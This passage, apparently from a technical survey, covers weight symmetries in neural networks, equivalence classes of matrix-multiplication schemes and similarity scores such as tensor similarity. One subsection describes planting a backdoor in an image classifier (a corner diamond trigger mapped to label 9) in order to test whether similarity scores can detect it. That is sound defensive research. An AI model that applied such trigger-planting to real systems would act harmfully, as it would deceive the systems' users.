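So far, having the same function has meant agreeing on every input in a continuous region. In practice, researchers compare networks on finitely many inputs, which allows much more variation in the weights. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) studies data-dependent symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the outputs on a given set of inputs but may change them on others.

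The ReLU network from the first section has such a symmetry for the single input (1, 1), where it outputs 2·3 + 1·2 = 8. If we change the incoming weights of neuron 2 from (3, −1) to (3, 1), its weighted sum rises from 2 to 4. If we also lower the outgoing weight of neuron 1 from 2 to 4/3, the output is still 4/3·3 + 1·4 = 8. But at (1, −1), the original network outputs 4 and the new one outputs 2.

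If we test the network on k data points, k neurons can compensate for changes to the others. Their outgoing weights have to satisfy k linear equations for each output, which have exactly one solution if the k neurons' activations on these points form an invertible matrix. We can then change the incoming and outgoing weights of all the other neurons freely. A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output has 1,100 weights. If we test it on 20 data points, 20 neurons compensate and the other 80 have 11 weights each, so this construction alone leaves 80·11 = 880 dimensions of freedom.

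Zhao and colleagues also trained a neural network to find such changes in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, two pretrained language models. For a fixed text of 16 tokens, the trained network adjusted the incoming weights of one hidden neuron and the outgoing weights of several others. In Pythia-1B, a random change of similar size altered the model's outputs about 129 times as much as this adjustment did. Without the compensating changes, the outputs changed 49 times as much as with them.

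These symmetries are only approximate, and the selected weights moved by just 0.069%, so the experiment doesn't produce a visibly different mechanism. The symmetries are expected from the linear equations, but the experiment shows that a learned search can find them in a trained transformer. In a small network with a sigmoid activation, the changed weights moved by 12%, and the outputs stayed almost the same on the chosen input but changed much more on new ones.

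More inputs can rule out such changes. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a condition from *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* under which a finite set of well-chosen inputs determines a ReLU network's weights up to rescaling. This guarantee covers only weights close to the original ones, so a network with more distant weights could still give the same outputs on all the chosen inputs.

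## Counting inequivalent networks: the case of matrix multiplication

For most trained networks, nobody can list the orbits in a fibre, because nobody has an exact description of the function. Matrix multiplication is an exception, since we know exactly which function the network has to compute. A method that multiplies two matrices using r products, which mathematicians call a scheme, is a bilinear layer with r hidden neurons and two separate inputs. Mathematicians have collected schemes since 1969, because using fewer products can speed up large computations, and have also studied when two schemes are essentially the same.

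### Strassen's seven products

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B takes eight products, two for each entry of the result C. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a scheme that takes seven. The last column below gives the products when A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| Neuron | Product | Where it goes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
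| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | +c₁₁, +c₂₂ | 65 |
| m₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | +c₂₁, −c₂₂ | 35 |
| m₃ | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | +c₁₂, +c₂₂ | −2 |
| m₄ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | +c₁₁, +c₂₁ | 8 |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | −c₁₁, +c₁₂ | 24 |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | +c₂₂ | 22 |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | +c₁₁ | −30 |

The entry c₁₁ is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches 1·5 + 2·7.

Each row of the table is a bilinear neuron. Neuron m₂ has l = (0, 0, 1, 1), r = (1, 0, 0, 0) and d = (0, 0, 1, −1), with matrix entries listed in the order 11, 12, 21, 22. Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3 × 3 Matrices*, writes every scheme in this form.

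A layer multiplies matrices correctly exactly when its layer tensor equals one fixed tensor of zeros and ones. Setting the entries of the two tensors equal gives the Brent equations, whose solutions make up the whole fibre. For 3 × 3 matrices and 23 neurons, there are 729 cubic equations in 621 weights. Kruskal's theorem doesn't prove that the solution is unique. For 2 × 2 matrices and seven neurons, it requires three Kruskal ranks that add up to at least 16, but the vectors have only four entries each, so the ranks add up to at most 12.

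### Which symmetries to admit

Reordering or rescaling the neurons of any bilinear layer doesn't change its function. Matrix multiplication has three more kinds of symmetry. These also transform the inputs and outputs, and they would change the function of most other layers.

The largest family consists of changes of basis. For any invertible matrices P, Q and R,

(PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹.

We can therefore apply a scheme to the transformed matrices and undo P and R at the output. For example, let P and R be the identity and let Q have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Strassen's first neuron then becomes

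(a₁₁ − a₂₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₁ + b₂₂).

With the numbers above, its value changes from 65 to 40, but the layer still outputs AB. The new neuron is not a rescaled copy of any of Strassen's seven.

The cyclic shift comes from the identity tr(ABX) = tr(BXA), where X is a third matrix. A scheme for AB also computes tr(ABX) as a sum of products of three factors, one for each matrix. The factor for X contains the outgoing weights, written as a transposed matrix. The identity allows the three factors to swap roles cyclically, so that outgoing weights become incoming ones. Transposition uses the rule (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ to exchange the two sides of the layer.

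Some of these changes only reorder Strassen's neurons. The cyclic shift, for example, takes m₃ to m₇, m₇ to m₂ and m₂ back to m₃. Moosbauer and Poole (2025), in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, point out this symmetry and another that reverses the rows and columns of every matrix.

The number of orbits depends on which of these changes we allow. In 1978, Hans de Groote proved that reordering, rescaling and changes of basis can turn Strassen's scheme into any other seven-product scheme for 2 × 2 matrices, so there is only one orbit. Without changes of basis, there are infinitely many orbits over the real numbers, because different choices of Q give different neuron tensors.

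The count becomes finite if we calculate modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Rescaling then has no effect. Six 2 × 2 matrices are invertible modulo 2, so there are 6³ = 216 choices of P, Q and R. Neuron m₁ is the only one whose weights form invertible matrices, and all three of its matrices are the identity. A change of basis keeps m₁ only if P = Q = R, and the six changes that satisfy this only reorder the other neurons. The 216 choices therefore produce 216/6 = 36 different schemes. These schemes form 36 orbits under reordering and rescaling, but one orbit if we add changes of basis, and this count doesn't determine whether they are 36 mechanisms or one.

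For larger matrices, too, the count depends on which symmetries are used. In *New ways to multiply 3 × 3-matrices*, Heule, Kauers and Seidl (2019) searched for schemes modulo 2 with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They found about 270,000 solutions that differed by more than the order of their products. Under all the symmetries, these solutions fell into about 13,000 orbits.

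*Equivalent Polyadic Decompositions of Matrix Multiplication Tensors* (Berger, Absil and colleagues, 2019) uses a smaller group that leaves out the cyclic shift and transposition. These two operations generate six rearrangements of the three factors, including the identity, so one orbit under the full group can contain up to six orbits under the smaller group.

### Rank patterns

The usual method for multiplying two 3 × 3 matrices takes 27 products. Julian Laderman published a scheme with 23 in 1976, and nobody has found one with fewer. Perminov cites an October 2026 proof that 23 is the minimum modulo 2. Every scheme with integer coefficients gives a scheme modulo 2, so 23 is also the minimum for integer coefficients. If we allow fractional coefficients, the minimum lies between 21 and 23.

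A quick way to show that two schemes are in different orbits is to compare the ranks of their weights. Each neuron has nine weights for A, nine for B and nine outgoing weights, and we can write each set as a 3 × 3 matrix. Here are four of Laderman's products with the ranks of these matrices:

| Product | Outputs that use it | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| (a₁₁ + a₁₂ + a₁₃ − a₂₁ − a₂₂ − a₃₂ − a₃₃)b₂₂ | c₁₂ | 3, 1, 1 |
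| (a₁₁ − a₂₁)(b₂₂ − b₁₂) | c₂₁, c₂₂ | 1, 1, 1 |
| (a₂₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ − b₁₂ + b₂₂) | c₁₂, c₂₁, c₂₂ | 2, 2, 2 |
| a₁₁b₁₁ | all except c₂₃ and c₃₂ | 1, 1, 3 |

In the third product, the weights for A form a matrix with rows (−1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Two of these rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 2. The whole scheme has 13 products with ranks (1, 1, 1), four with (2, 2, 2), and two each with (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3).

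Multiplying a matrix by invertible matrices, rescaling it, or transposing it doesn't change its rank. The cyclic shift and transposition rearrange the three positions in the same way for every product. To get an invariant, we sort the 23 triples of ranks under each of the six arrangements of the positions, and define the rank pattern as the sorted list that comes first in lexicographic order.

Schemes with different rank patterns are in different orbits. For example, Perminov found a scheme with 138 nonzero coefficients, fewer than any previously published scheme. It has 15 products with ranks (1, 1, 1), four with (2, 2, 2), and four in which one rank is 2 and the others are 1. Unlike Laderman's scheme, it has no matrix of rank 3, so the two cannot be equivalent.

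Two schemes with the same rank pattern are not necessarily equivalent. The collection of Heule and colleagues has grown to 17,376 pairwise inequivalent schemes, but Perminov counts only 387 rank patterns among them, an average of about 45 schemes per pattern. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *A Normal Form for Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, report that almost 1,000 of these schemes can share one pattern.

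In November 2026, Perminov published 62,029 schemes with 23 products, each with a different rank pattern. They include all 387 patterns from the earlier collection and all 568 from Mårtensson and colleagues' collection. Those two collections share 184 patterns, so together they have 771. The other 61,258 of Perminov's schemes have patterns found in neither. Adding these 61,258 to the 17,376 schemes of Heule and colleagues gives at least 78,634 inequivalent schemes.

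Coarser invariants give smaller numbers for the same schemes:

| Invariant | Values among the 17,376 schemes | Values among the 62,029 schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank pattern | 387 | 62,029 |
| Rank triples, ignoring the order within each triple | 303 | 7,930 |
| Total rank for A, for B and for the output, in any order | 91 | 530 |

Every number in the table is a lower bound on the number of orbits in that collection, and an invariant that doesn't separate orbits never gives an upper bound. The lower bound can be weak, as in the middle column, where the true number is 17,376.

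Perminov attributes the large number of patterns to the many ways of combining a few types of product. Nearly every scheme contains products with ranks (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2), but the numbers of each type vary almost independently. A search can therefore keep finding new patterns for a long time.

### Testing two schemes for equivalence

We can decide whether two schemes are equivalent by looking for a change that turns one into the other. Heule and colleagues pick a product of the first scheme and guess which product of the second it becomes. Let U be the matrix of the first product's weights for A, and U′ the matrix of the guessed product's weights for A. If the guess is right, then PUQ⁻¹ = U′, or PU = U′Q, which is linear in the unknown matrices P and Q. The other two factors give similar equations, and each further guess adds more, so wrong guesses usually fail early. Comparing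 the matrices' ranks beforehand rules out many guesses.

This test works modulo 2. Over the real numbers, each product can also have its own scale factors, which makes the equations nonlinear. Berger and colleagues make them linear again by treating the combined effect of P and Q on the weights as one large unknown matrix. They prove that this introduces no false solutions if, for at least one of the three factors, the weight vectors can't be split into groups that lie in linearly independent subspaces. All the schemes in their experiments met this condition.

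Testing pairs for equivalence gets slow for large collections. A collection of 17,376 schemes has about 151 million pairs, though differing rank patterns immediately show that many of these pairs are inequivalent. With a normal form, each scheme needs only one calculation, followed by a search for identical normal forms.

### The normal form of Kauers and Moosbauer

Kauers and Moosbauer write a scheme as a table with one row for each product and three matrices in each row. The algorithm builds the normal form one row at a time:

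1. Compute the rank triple of every row. Arrange the columns and rows so that the list of triples comes last in lexicographic order. If several column orders tie, follow each of them.
2. Take the rows with the largest triple and apply changes of basis to them. Keep the smallest row that results, using a fixed rule for ordering matrices. This is the first row of the normal form.
3. Keep only the changes of basis that leave this row as it is.
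4. Find the next row in the same way, using only the remaining changes of basis. If several rows can produce the same smallest row, follow each of them.
5. When no rows are left, choose the smallest of the completed tables.

Strassen's scheme modulo 2 can be worked out by hand. Neuron m₁ has ranks (2, 2, 2) and the other six have (1, 1, 1), so m₁ comes first, as three identity matrices. This leaves only the six changes of basis with P = Q = R. In the second row, the smallest possible first matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). For each of the six remaining neurons, exactly one of the six changes gives this matrix, and the resulting row is always m₃. Only the identity change leaves m₃ as it is, so the other five rows only need sorting. The six column orders all give the same table, because the cyclic shift and transposition only reorder Strassen's neurons modulo 2. The full group has 7!·6·216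 = 6,531,840 members, but after the first row we had to try only six changes on six neurons.

Every table the algorithm produces is equivalent to the original scheme. For two equivalent schemes, the algorithm has the same choices at each step, so it ends with the same table. The final table is therefore a normal form.

For 3 × 3 matrices modulo 2, there are 168³ = 4,741,632 changes of basis, 6 column arrangements and 23! orders of the rows. Kauers and Moosbauer avoid trying every change of basis, even for the first row. If the first matrix in that row is invertible, for instance, its smallest form is the identity, and linear algebra gives the changes of basis that produce it. Computing a normal form took 1.87 seconds on average, and testing a pair for equivalence took 0.0092 seconds. Computing a new scheme's normal form and looking it up in a list of known normal forms is therefore faster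 than testing the scheme against each entry once the list has at least 204 entries.

The algorithm works over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements where we can divide by anything except zero. The smallest is arithmetic modulo 2, which has 168 invertible 3 × 3 matrices. The algorithm still works in principle modulo 3, but there are 11,232 such matrices. Over the real numbers there are infinitely many, and there may be no smallest row, because a row that contains 1 can become one that contains 0.1, then 0.01, and so on.

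### Why "how many?" has no single answer

Over the real numbers, we can often change a scheme continuously without changing the function it computes. The usual method for 2 × 2 matrices computes a₁₁b₁₁ for c₁₁ and a₁₁b₁₂ for c₁₂. For any number t, we can replace the first product with a₁₁(b₁₁ + t·b₁₂) and subtract t times the second product from c₁₁. The extra terms cancel, so every t gives a correct scheme with eight products. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) calls this kind of change a flip and uses it with t = 1. This change is possible whenever two products share a factor, and two neurons with proportional output columns allow the same kind of change.

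A family with a free parameter can contain only finitely many orbits. In this example, multiplying the second column of B by a suitable nonzero number, and dividing the second column of the output by it, turns any nonzero t into any other. The family therefore contains two orbits, one for t = 0 and one for all other values. They differ because every factor in the usual method (t = 0) appears in two products, up to scale, while b₁₁ + t·b₁₂ appears in only one when t is nonzero.

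For 3 × 3 matrices, Heule and colleagues found families of schemes with 17 independent parameters. If we fix two of the three factors in every product, the Brent equations become linear in the third. When they have more than one solution, the scheme gains a parameter, and repeating this with other factors can add more. Laderman's scheme gained no parameters this way. Changes of basis alone have 24 parameters, because P, Q and R have 27 entries in total and the overall scale of each matrix only rescales the neurons. Some of the 17 parameters may therefore move a scheme within its orbit, so we can't conclude that the orbits form a 17-dimensional space.

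Berger and colleagues found real schemes numerically and used their equivalence test to compare them. For 3 × 3 matrices, and even for 2 × 3 matrices times 3 × 2 matrices, two schemes were very likely to be inequivalent. We would expect this if the orbits form continuous families, but a very large finite number of orbits could give the same result.

The number system also changes the count. Modulo 2, there are only finitely many schemes of a given size, and some have no counterpart over the integers. Kauers and Moosbauer found more than 100,000 schemes modulo 2 that multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products, and none extends even to arithmetic modulo 4. Conversely, a scheme with coefficients of ½ has no direct counterpart modulo 2. Of Perminov's 62,029 schemes, 21,585 use only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, 22,130 use other integers, and 18,314 use fractions. These classes partly reflect what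 the search has found, because a scheme with simpler coefficients may exist for the same rank pattern. In *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs*, Perminov (2025) took 164 known schemes of various sizes, looked for versions with only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and found them for 92.

Equivalence can depend on the number system. Over the rational numbers, a change of basis that doubles the first coordinate turns the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) into the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Modulo 2, the second matrix is the identity and the first is not, so no change of basis relates them. Two schemes that are inequivalent modulo 2 could therefore be equivalent over the rationals. Kauers and Moosbauer note that Heule and colleagues proved their schemes inequivalent only modulo 2. The total of 78,634 is correct only if those schemes are also inequivalent over the rationals.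 The count of 62,029 schemes with different rank patterns doesn't depend on this condition.

Finally, every search finds some orbits more easily than others. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two random samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The two older collections contain 387 and 568 patterns, with 184 in common, so the same calculation gives 387·568/184, or about 1,200 patterns in total. Both collections use only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and Perminov has already found 21,585 patterns with these coefficients. The true total is therefore at least 18 times the estimate, which is too low because the searches did not sample patterns evenly.

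In one search strategy, Heule and colleagues copied about half of the coefficients from a known scheme and used a SAT solver to find the rest. In another, they set many terms to zero because known schemes have few nonzero terms. Kauers and Moosbauer instead started from the standard algorithm and made random flips, merging products when possible. They reached 64,061 orbits modulo 2 but missed some of the roughly 17,000 that the SAT solver had found. No flip is possible in Laderman's scheme, so no sequence of flips among 23-product schemes can reach it.

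### Orbits, connected families and volumes

Over the real numbers, we can count connected families instead of orbits. Two schemes belong to the same family if we can continuously change one into the other, passing only through correct schemes with the same number of products. This count is finite because the real solutions of finitely many polynomial equations form finitely many connected pieces. The eight-product schemes with parameter t fall into two orbits but belong to one family.

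Random flips give some information about families. Kauers and Moosbauer's 64,061 orbits form 584 groups, and flips connect the orbits within each group but not between groups. Over the real numbers, a flip is a continuous path, since t can increase from 0 to 1, so real schemes connected by flips belong to one family. But 584 is not a count of real families, because the groups consist of schemes modulo 2 and some real schemes may be connected by paths that are not made of flips. The count also doesn't show how much the groups differ in size. One contains 681 orbits, while Laderman's scheme forms a group by itself.

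Volume measures how much of the space an orbit or family takes up. Modulo 2, we can measure size by counting schemes instead. If we ignore the order of the products, the symmetry group for 3 × 3 matrices has 28,449,792 members. An orbit contains that many schemes if only the identity leaves each of its schemes unchanged. If six members of the group leave a scheme unchanged, its orbit is one sixth of that size, so a uniform random draw from all schemes would land in it one sixth as often as in a full-sized orbit.

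Over the real numbers, we have to choose a probability distribution to measure volumes, and different choices give different volumes on the same quotient. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, start with a distribution on the weights and give each set of orbits the total probability of the weights in it. Suppose two weights w and a matter only through their product wa. If both are uniform between −1 and 1, the product has a 33% probability of lying between −0.1 and 0.1. If both follow a standard normal distribution, the probability is 22%. If we instead make the product itself uniform between −1 and 1, the probability is 10%.

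Aladrah and Anselmi propose choosing a distribution that gives more probability to functions with a larger volume of equivalent weights. They tested whether this predicts where training ends. In a regression model whose coefficients are products of two weights, the average mismatch with the trained models was about 41% smaller than under a neutral distribution. For the query and key matrices of an attention layer, the improvement was smaller and depended on the scale of the original distribution. Volume can therefore help predict some of the functions that training reaches, but counting where training actually ends is still necessary.

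### Counting the results of training runs

Perminov's collection comes closest to such a count. More than half of its schemes came from gradient descent combined with steps that solve for one of the three weight matrices while holding the others fixed. Gradient-based training can therefore end in more than 31,000 different orbits of the same fibre. But the program kept only one scheme for each rank pattern, so the collection does not record how often each orbit occurred.

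Suppose we train such a layer 100 times and no two runs end in the same orbit. There are 4,950 pairs of runs, so if there are M equally likely orbits, the probability of this result is about e^(−4950/M). This probability is below 5% when M is less than about 1,650, so M is unlikely to be smaller than that, but the result sets no upper limit on M.

If all 100 runs end in the same orbit instead, the other orbits together probably occur in fewer than 3% of runs, though there may still be thousands of them. Different starting weights, a different learning rate or a penalty on large weights could make them common. The number of orbits found by training therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the fibre.

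The count is harder to interpret for ordinary networks, because two runs rarely compute exactly the same function. Their invariants may differ because the functions differ, not because the runs compute the same function in different ways. Small errors can also change ranks. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has rank 1, but replacing the last zero with 0.000001 raises the rank to 2. Perminov's training method pushes the coefficients towards 0, ±½, ±1 and ±2, and the program then converts them to exact values and checks the Brent equations. Most networks have no such target values, so comparing them requires a measure of similarity that tolerates small differences.

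## Measuring how alike two networks are

Two trained networks are nearly always in different orbits, and invariants can show this, but researchers usually want to know how alike the networks are. They therefore compute similarity scores from the weights, the outputs on some inputs, or the internal activations. These scores can disagree completely, even for a layer with two neurons.

### Three scores for a two-neuron layer

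A bilinear layer with two neurons computes x₁² + x₂² if neuron 1 has incoming weights (1, 0) on both sides, neuron 2 has (0, 1) on both sides, and both outgoing weights are 1. We compare this layer with a copy whose neurons are in the opposite order, and with a layer that computes x₁² − x₂² because its second neuron has an outgoing weight of −1.

Each score is the cosine between two lists of numbers, which is their inner product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. It lies between −1 and 1 and is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. The lists can contain the layers' ten weights, their outputs on a data set, or the entries of their layer tensors. Suppose x₂ is zero on every input in the data set, like a pixel that is always black.

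| Compared with x₁² + x₂² | Raw weights | Outputs on the data | Layer tensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer, neurons swapped | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁² − x₂² | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing raw weights gives a higher score to the layer with one sign changed, which computes a different function, than to the swapped copy. The squares of the ten weights add up to 6 in every layer. The swapped copy agrees with the original only in its outgoing weights, so it scores 2/6. Changing one sign leaves an inner product of 4, so that layer scores 4/6. Comparing outputs on the data does not distinguish any of the layers, although at (0, 1), which is outside the data, the original outputs 1 and the layer with the changed sign outputs −1. Comparing the layer tensors gives the expected results.

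Matching neurons before comparing the weights would correct the score of the swapped copy, but not that of the earlier rotated layer, ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², because its neurons differ from the original's even though its layer tensor is the same.

### Tensor similarity

In May 2026, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proposed a score of the last kind, called tensor similarity. They first symmetrise the tensors, because exchanging l and r changes a neuron tensor but not the function. For a neuron that computes x₁x₂, the tensors before and after the exchange have a cosine of 0. Averaging each tensor over the two orders of its input indices raises the cosine to 1. If S and T are the symmetrised layer tensors, the score is

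sim(S, T) = ⟨S, T⟩ / (‖S‖ ‖T‖),

where ⟨S, T⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖S‖ is the square root of ⟨S, S⟩.

For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a cosine of 1 means that S = λT for some positive λ, so the functions differ by the same factor. Conversely, if the functions differ by a positive factor λ, the symmetrised tensors do too, because each function determines its symmetrised tensor.

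Tensor similarity ignores whether a network's outputs are multiplied by a positive number. This does no harm if only a classifier's top answer matters, but a language model converts its outputs into probabilities. If the only two possible next words have outputs 1 and 0, doubling the outputs raises the probability of the first word from 73% to 88%, yet the tensor similarity between the original and doubled networks is 1.

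We can also use the score to compare parts of networks. The tensor entries that belong to one output form a slice, and comparing slices shows whether that output has changed. Subtracting one network's tensor from another's gives a tensor for the change between them, which we can compare with other networks.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define a Gaussian version, which measures how well the outputs agree on average over random inputs with independent, normally distributed coordinates. For layers with one output and no biases, the inner product becomes

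2⟨S, T⟩ + tr(S)·tr(T).

The average involves four input factors, two from each layer, and Isserlis's theorem turns it into a sum over the three ways of pairing them. Two pairings connect S with T, and the third pairs the indices within each tensor, which gives the traces. For x₁² and x₂², the original score is 0, but the Gaussian score is 1/3 because neither output is ever negative. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the Gaussian version as a stricter notion of equivalence. For a single layer, however, a score of 1 means the same thing in both versions, so they differ only in how they grade functions that are not equivalent.

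Computing the score takes no data, but both versions assume that all input directions can be treated alike. If x₁ typically varies ten times as much as x₂, we can write x₁ = 10z₁ so that z₁ and x₂ vary equally. The functions x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² then become 100z₁² + x₂² and 100z₁² − x₂², and their similarity rises from 0 to 0.9998.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small bilinear layers to find the second-highest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the agreement of the layers' outputs on their own inputs. For the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10, the correlation was only 0.61. That number is almost never the second-highest, so many of the weights have no effect on the answers but still count towards the tensor.

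### Forgetting, a backdoor and modular addition

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score on networks that read house numbers from greyscale photographs in the SVHN data set. Each network has a linear embedding, one bilinear layer with 256 hidden neurons, and a linear output. In one experiment, they trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then added the other digits one at a time. They continued training on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9s so that the network would forget them, and then put them back.

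The slice for digit 9 was nearly the same in all stages without 9s, including the stage after they were removed. It was almost orthogonal to the slice in the stages with 9s. Removing the 9s changed the slices for the other digits much less. Cosines of raw weights and comparisons of the outputs showed the same pattern only weakly.

They also compared separate training runs. They took a second network, trained from a different random seed, and subtracted its tensor before it learned the digit 9 from its tensor afterwards. The first network's similarity to this difference fell when the 9s were removed from its training data and recovered when they were put back. The comparison works because both networks share the same input basis, the pixels, even though their hidden neurons do not correspond.

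Another experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. In a further phase of training, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculated a separation score for each measure, namely the average similarity of checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from the same side of the attack minus the average similarity of checkpoints from opposite sides:

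| What they compared | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Layer tensor | 0.24 |
| Slice for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Outputs on images with the diamond separate the checkpoints best, but an analyst who has such images already knows the trigger. Without this knowledge, the layer tensor does moderately better than the raw weights. The test also favors raw weights, because neurons rarely change places within a single training run. The slice for digit 9 is more sensitive, and an analyst who doesn't know the target could compute all ten slices. But the method requires a checkpoint from before the attack, and a low similarity shows only that the function has changed, not whether the change is a backdoor or harmless.

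The remaining one-layer experiment trained a network on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. Networks trained on this task often memorise the training examples first and only much later give correct answers for new ones, which researchers call grokking. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the untrained network, memorisation and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after accuracy on new examples reached 100%, as did the set of frequencies the network uses to represent the numbers, which settled only near the end of training.

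Some of this late change may not affect the output for any valid input. The layer has 226 input coordinates, 113 for each number. In a valid input, exactly one coordinate in each half is 1 and the rest are 0. Leaving biases aside, each output has 25,651 quadratic coefficients. Of these, 12,656 multiply two different coordinates from the same half, whose product is always zero on a valid input. Almost half of the coefficients therefore contribute to the score without affecting any valid input's output.

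### The same function with a score of zero

A stack of bilinear layers computes a polynomial whose degree doubles with every layer. Three layers give degree 8, so with 128 inputs the full tensor has about 7 × 10¹⁶ entries for each output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues work through the layers in order instead of building this tensor. They keep a matrix G whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of output i of one network's current layer with output j of the other's. The current layers have weights L, R, D in one network and L′, R′, D′ in the other.

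1. Start with G equal to the identity.
2. Compute the four products LGL′ᵀ, RGR′ᵀ, LGR′ᵀ and RGL′ᵀ.
3. Multiply LGL′ᵀ and RGR′ᵀ entry by entry, do the same with LGR′ᵀ and RGL′ᵀ, and add the results to get a matrix E.
4. Replace G with DED′ᵀ and continue with the next layer.

The sum of the diagonal entries of the last G is the inner product of the two networks, up to a constant factor that cancels in the score. The same calculation on each network paired with itself gives the norms. For x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂², the four products are all the identity, so E is twice the identity and G is 2·(1 − 1) = 0.

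This recursion symmetrises each layer separately, and that is not enough to recognise equal functions. We can compute x₁x₂x₃x₄ with two bilinear layers in different ways:

| | Outputs of layer 1 | Output of layer 2 | At (1, 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ | (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) | 2·12 = 24 |
| Network 2 | x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ | (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄) | 3·8 = 24 |

The two networks give the same output on every input, but their score is 0. After the first layer, G compares x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. All four products are different, so every entry of G is zero, and G stays zero in the next layer.

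Symmetrising the whole tensor would solve the problem, because averaging over all 24 orders of the indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives both networks the same tensor. Symmetrising layer by layer averages network 1 over only the eight orders that keep 1 paired with 2, and network 2 over only the eight that keep 1 paired with 3. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues rule out symmetrising the whole tensor for deep networks because it would require building that tensor in full. They describe symmetrising layer by layer as enough for a principled comparison of networks with the same layer structure, but networks 1 and 2 have the same layer structure and still get different tensors.

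For deep networks, a score of 1 still means that the functions are positive multiples of each other, but equal functions can have any of several lower scores. The two networks in the previous example, which compute (x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)² through different intermediate quantities, have a score of 4/√96, or about 0.41.

The score from the recursion therefore depends partly on how a network computes its function. It depends on how products are grouped across layers, but not on how the work is divided within a layer. For example, the two single layers that compute x₁² − x₂², one with one multiplication and the other with two, get a score of 1. The exact Gaussian score depends only on the function, so it would be 1 for networks 1 and 2. The recursion does not compute this exact score, because the exact average also pairs inputs from different branches of the network.

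In the one experiment on a deep network, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters on about four billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. The model uses only polynomial attention, with no hidden layers of neurons. They compared 101 checkpoints. Comparing raw weights and outputs distinguished only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several blocks of checkpoints with sharp transitions between them. The experiment doesn't identify what changed at these transitions.

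The paper does not state which version of the score produced this result. Its general definition uses the Gaussian average, but its algorithm for deep networks is the recursion. Another comparison in the same experiment, of the checkpoints' outputs on random Gaussian inputs, suggests that it was the recursion. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report that only tensor similarity showed the later blocks, but an exact Gaussian score should have looked much like the output comparison. Differences in input scale and the model's final normalisation may explain part of the gap. If the score did come from the recursion, the blocks may partly reflect a change in how the computation is split between the two layers, not a change in the function.

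### How well polynomial networks perform

Tensor similarity works only for networks that compute polynomials. It does not cover ReLU layers, the usual gated layers or standard attention, which turns scores into weights with an exponential function. Its practical value therefore depends on how well polynomial replacements perform.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite a comparison of language models with about 500 million parameters. Bilinear layers again did about as well as gated ones, but a model that also used polynomial attention needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. That model had about 10% more parameters because polynomial attention uses two sets of queries and keys. Smaller polynomial models did much worse, possibly because the training settings suited standard attention at that size.

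These results suggest that polynomial models can come close to standard ones at this scale, but they don't show whether the same is true of much larger models. The polynomial models in the comparison normalised their queries and keys. This normalisation is not a polynomial operation, so exact tensor similarity would not apply to these models without further changes.

### Comparing activations

For standard networks, researchers often compare activations instead. A common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, we subtract the average activation and make a table of the inner products between its activations on every pair of inputs. In its linear form, CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

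CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

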